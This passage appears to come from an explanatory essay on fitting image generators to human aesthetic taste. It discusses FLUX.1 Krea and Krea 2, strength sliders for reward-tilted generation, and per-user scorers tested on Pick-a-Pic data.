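FLUX.1 Krea did better than the other FLUX versions on Guo and colleagues' unattractive prompts, with a larger drop in HPSv3 score (4.37, compared with 3.17 for FLUX.1-dev). However, the choice of taste may not explain this result, because FLUX.1 Krea started from a version of FLUX without preference training and may have been trained only lightly after that. A fair test would train the same generator by the same amount on one person's taste and on the pooled taste of many people.

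In 2026, the company moved towards offering many styles. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that filtering training pictures by aesthetic score builds in a bias, for example against deliberate motion blur. They used such scores only to remove extremely poor pictures. Users of Krea 2 can supply reference pictures for a style and set how strongly each one counts. The company also released a version without the final stages of training. *Krea 2* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) recommends this version for people who want to fine-tune the model themselves.

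### Letting the user set the strength

A developer can also let users decide how much a scorer's taste should count. If gradient training produced an adapter, the developer only needs to add a slider for its strength. Clark and colleagues tested different strengths, but they judged the results with another scorer and did not ask users to choose a setting.

A slider of this kind can restore variety, but it can't steer the generator towards a taste different from the scorer's. In the three-style example, a reward-tilted generator produces each style a third of the time with λ = 0, and moderate pictures 92% of the time with λ = 5. Vivid and muted pictures have the same score, so they stay equally likely at every λ. Someone who loves vivid pictures can get more of them by lowering λ, but the share of muted pictures rises by the same amount.

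### Scorers fitted to one person

To favour vivid pictures for one user and muted ones for another, the scorer itself has to differ between users. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, fit such a scorer to each person's past choices. A separate network for everyone would need far too much data, so all users share a network that gives each picture 50 scores, s(x, c), and only the weights on these scores are personal:

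r_u(x, c) = w_u · s(x, c), with w_u = G + b_u.

Here G holds the weights common to all users, and b_u is how user u's weights differ from them. To get the 50 scores, Bai and colleagues had a vision-language model label 50,000 pictures for about 512 attributes, such as art style and mood, and compressed the labels with a second network. They fitted the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss and penalised large values of b_u, so the weights for a user with few recorded choices stay close to the common ones.

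They tested PAT on 631 people from the Pick-a-Pic data, with 50 unseen choices for each. It predicted 77.1% of these choices correctly, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. Personal weights helped even the users with the fewest recorded choices, between 11 and 20. The overall gain is good evidence that some of the disagreement between people is consistent personal taste, which a single scorer for everyone has to treat as noise.

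The evidence that people get better pictures is weaker. Bai and colleagues used each personal scorer to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5, without changing the generator. GPT-5.5 then wrote a profile of each user's taste from ten of their earlier choices and judged whether the personalised picture or the ordinary one suited that profile better. It picked the personalised picture 63.0% of the time. The users never saw the pictures, so this shows only that the personal scorers and GPT-5.5, both working from users' past choices, tend to agree.

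The same experiment tested a version of the defenders' advice to ask for what you want. A vision-language model summarised each user's taste in words from four past choices, and Bai and colleagues added the summary to the prompt. The resulting pictures won 55.7% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, so the summaries helped less than the personal scorer. But the summaries were based on much less information about most users, and people may describe their own taste better than a model can infer it.

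The personalised pictures had no consistent advantage when scored by PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, winning between 45% and 52% of comparisons with each scorer. If the 63.0% reflects what users would have chosen, a developer who relied on these common scorers would have missed the improvement.
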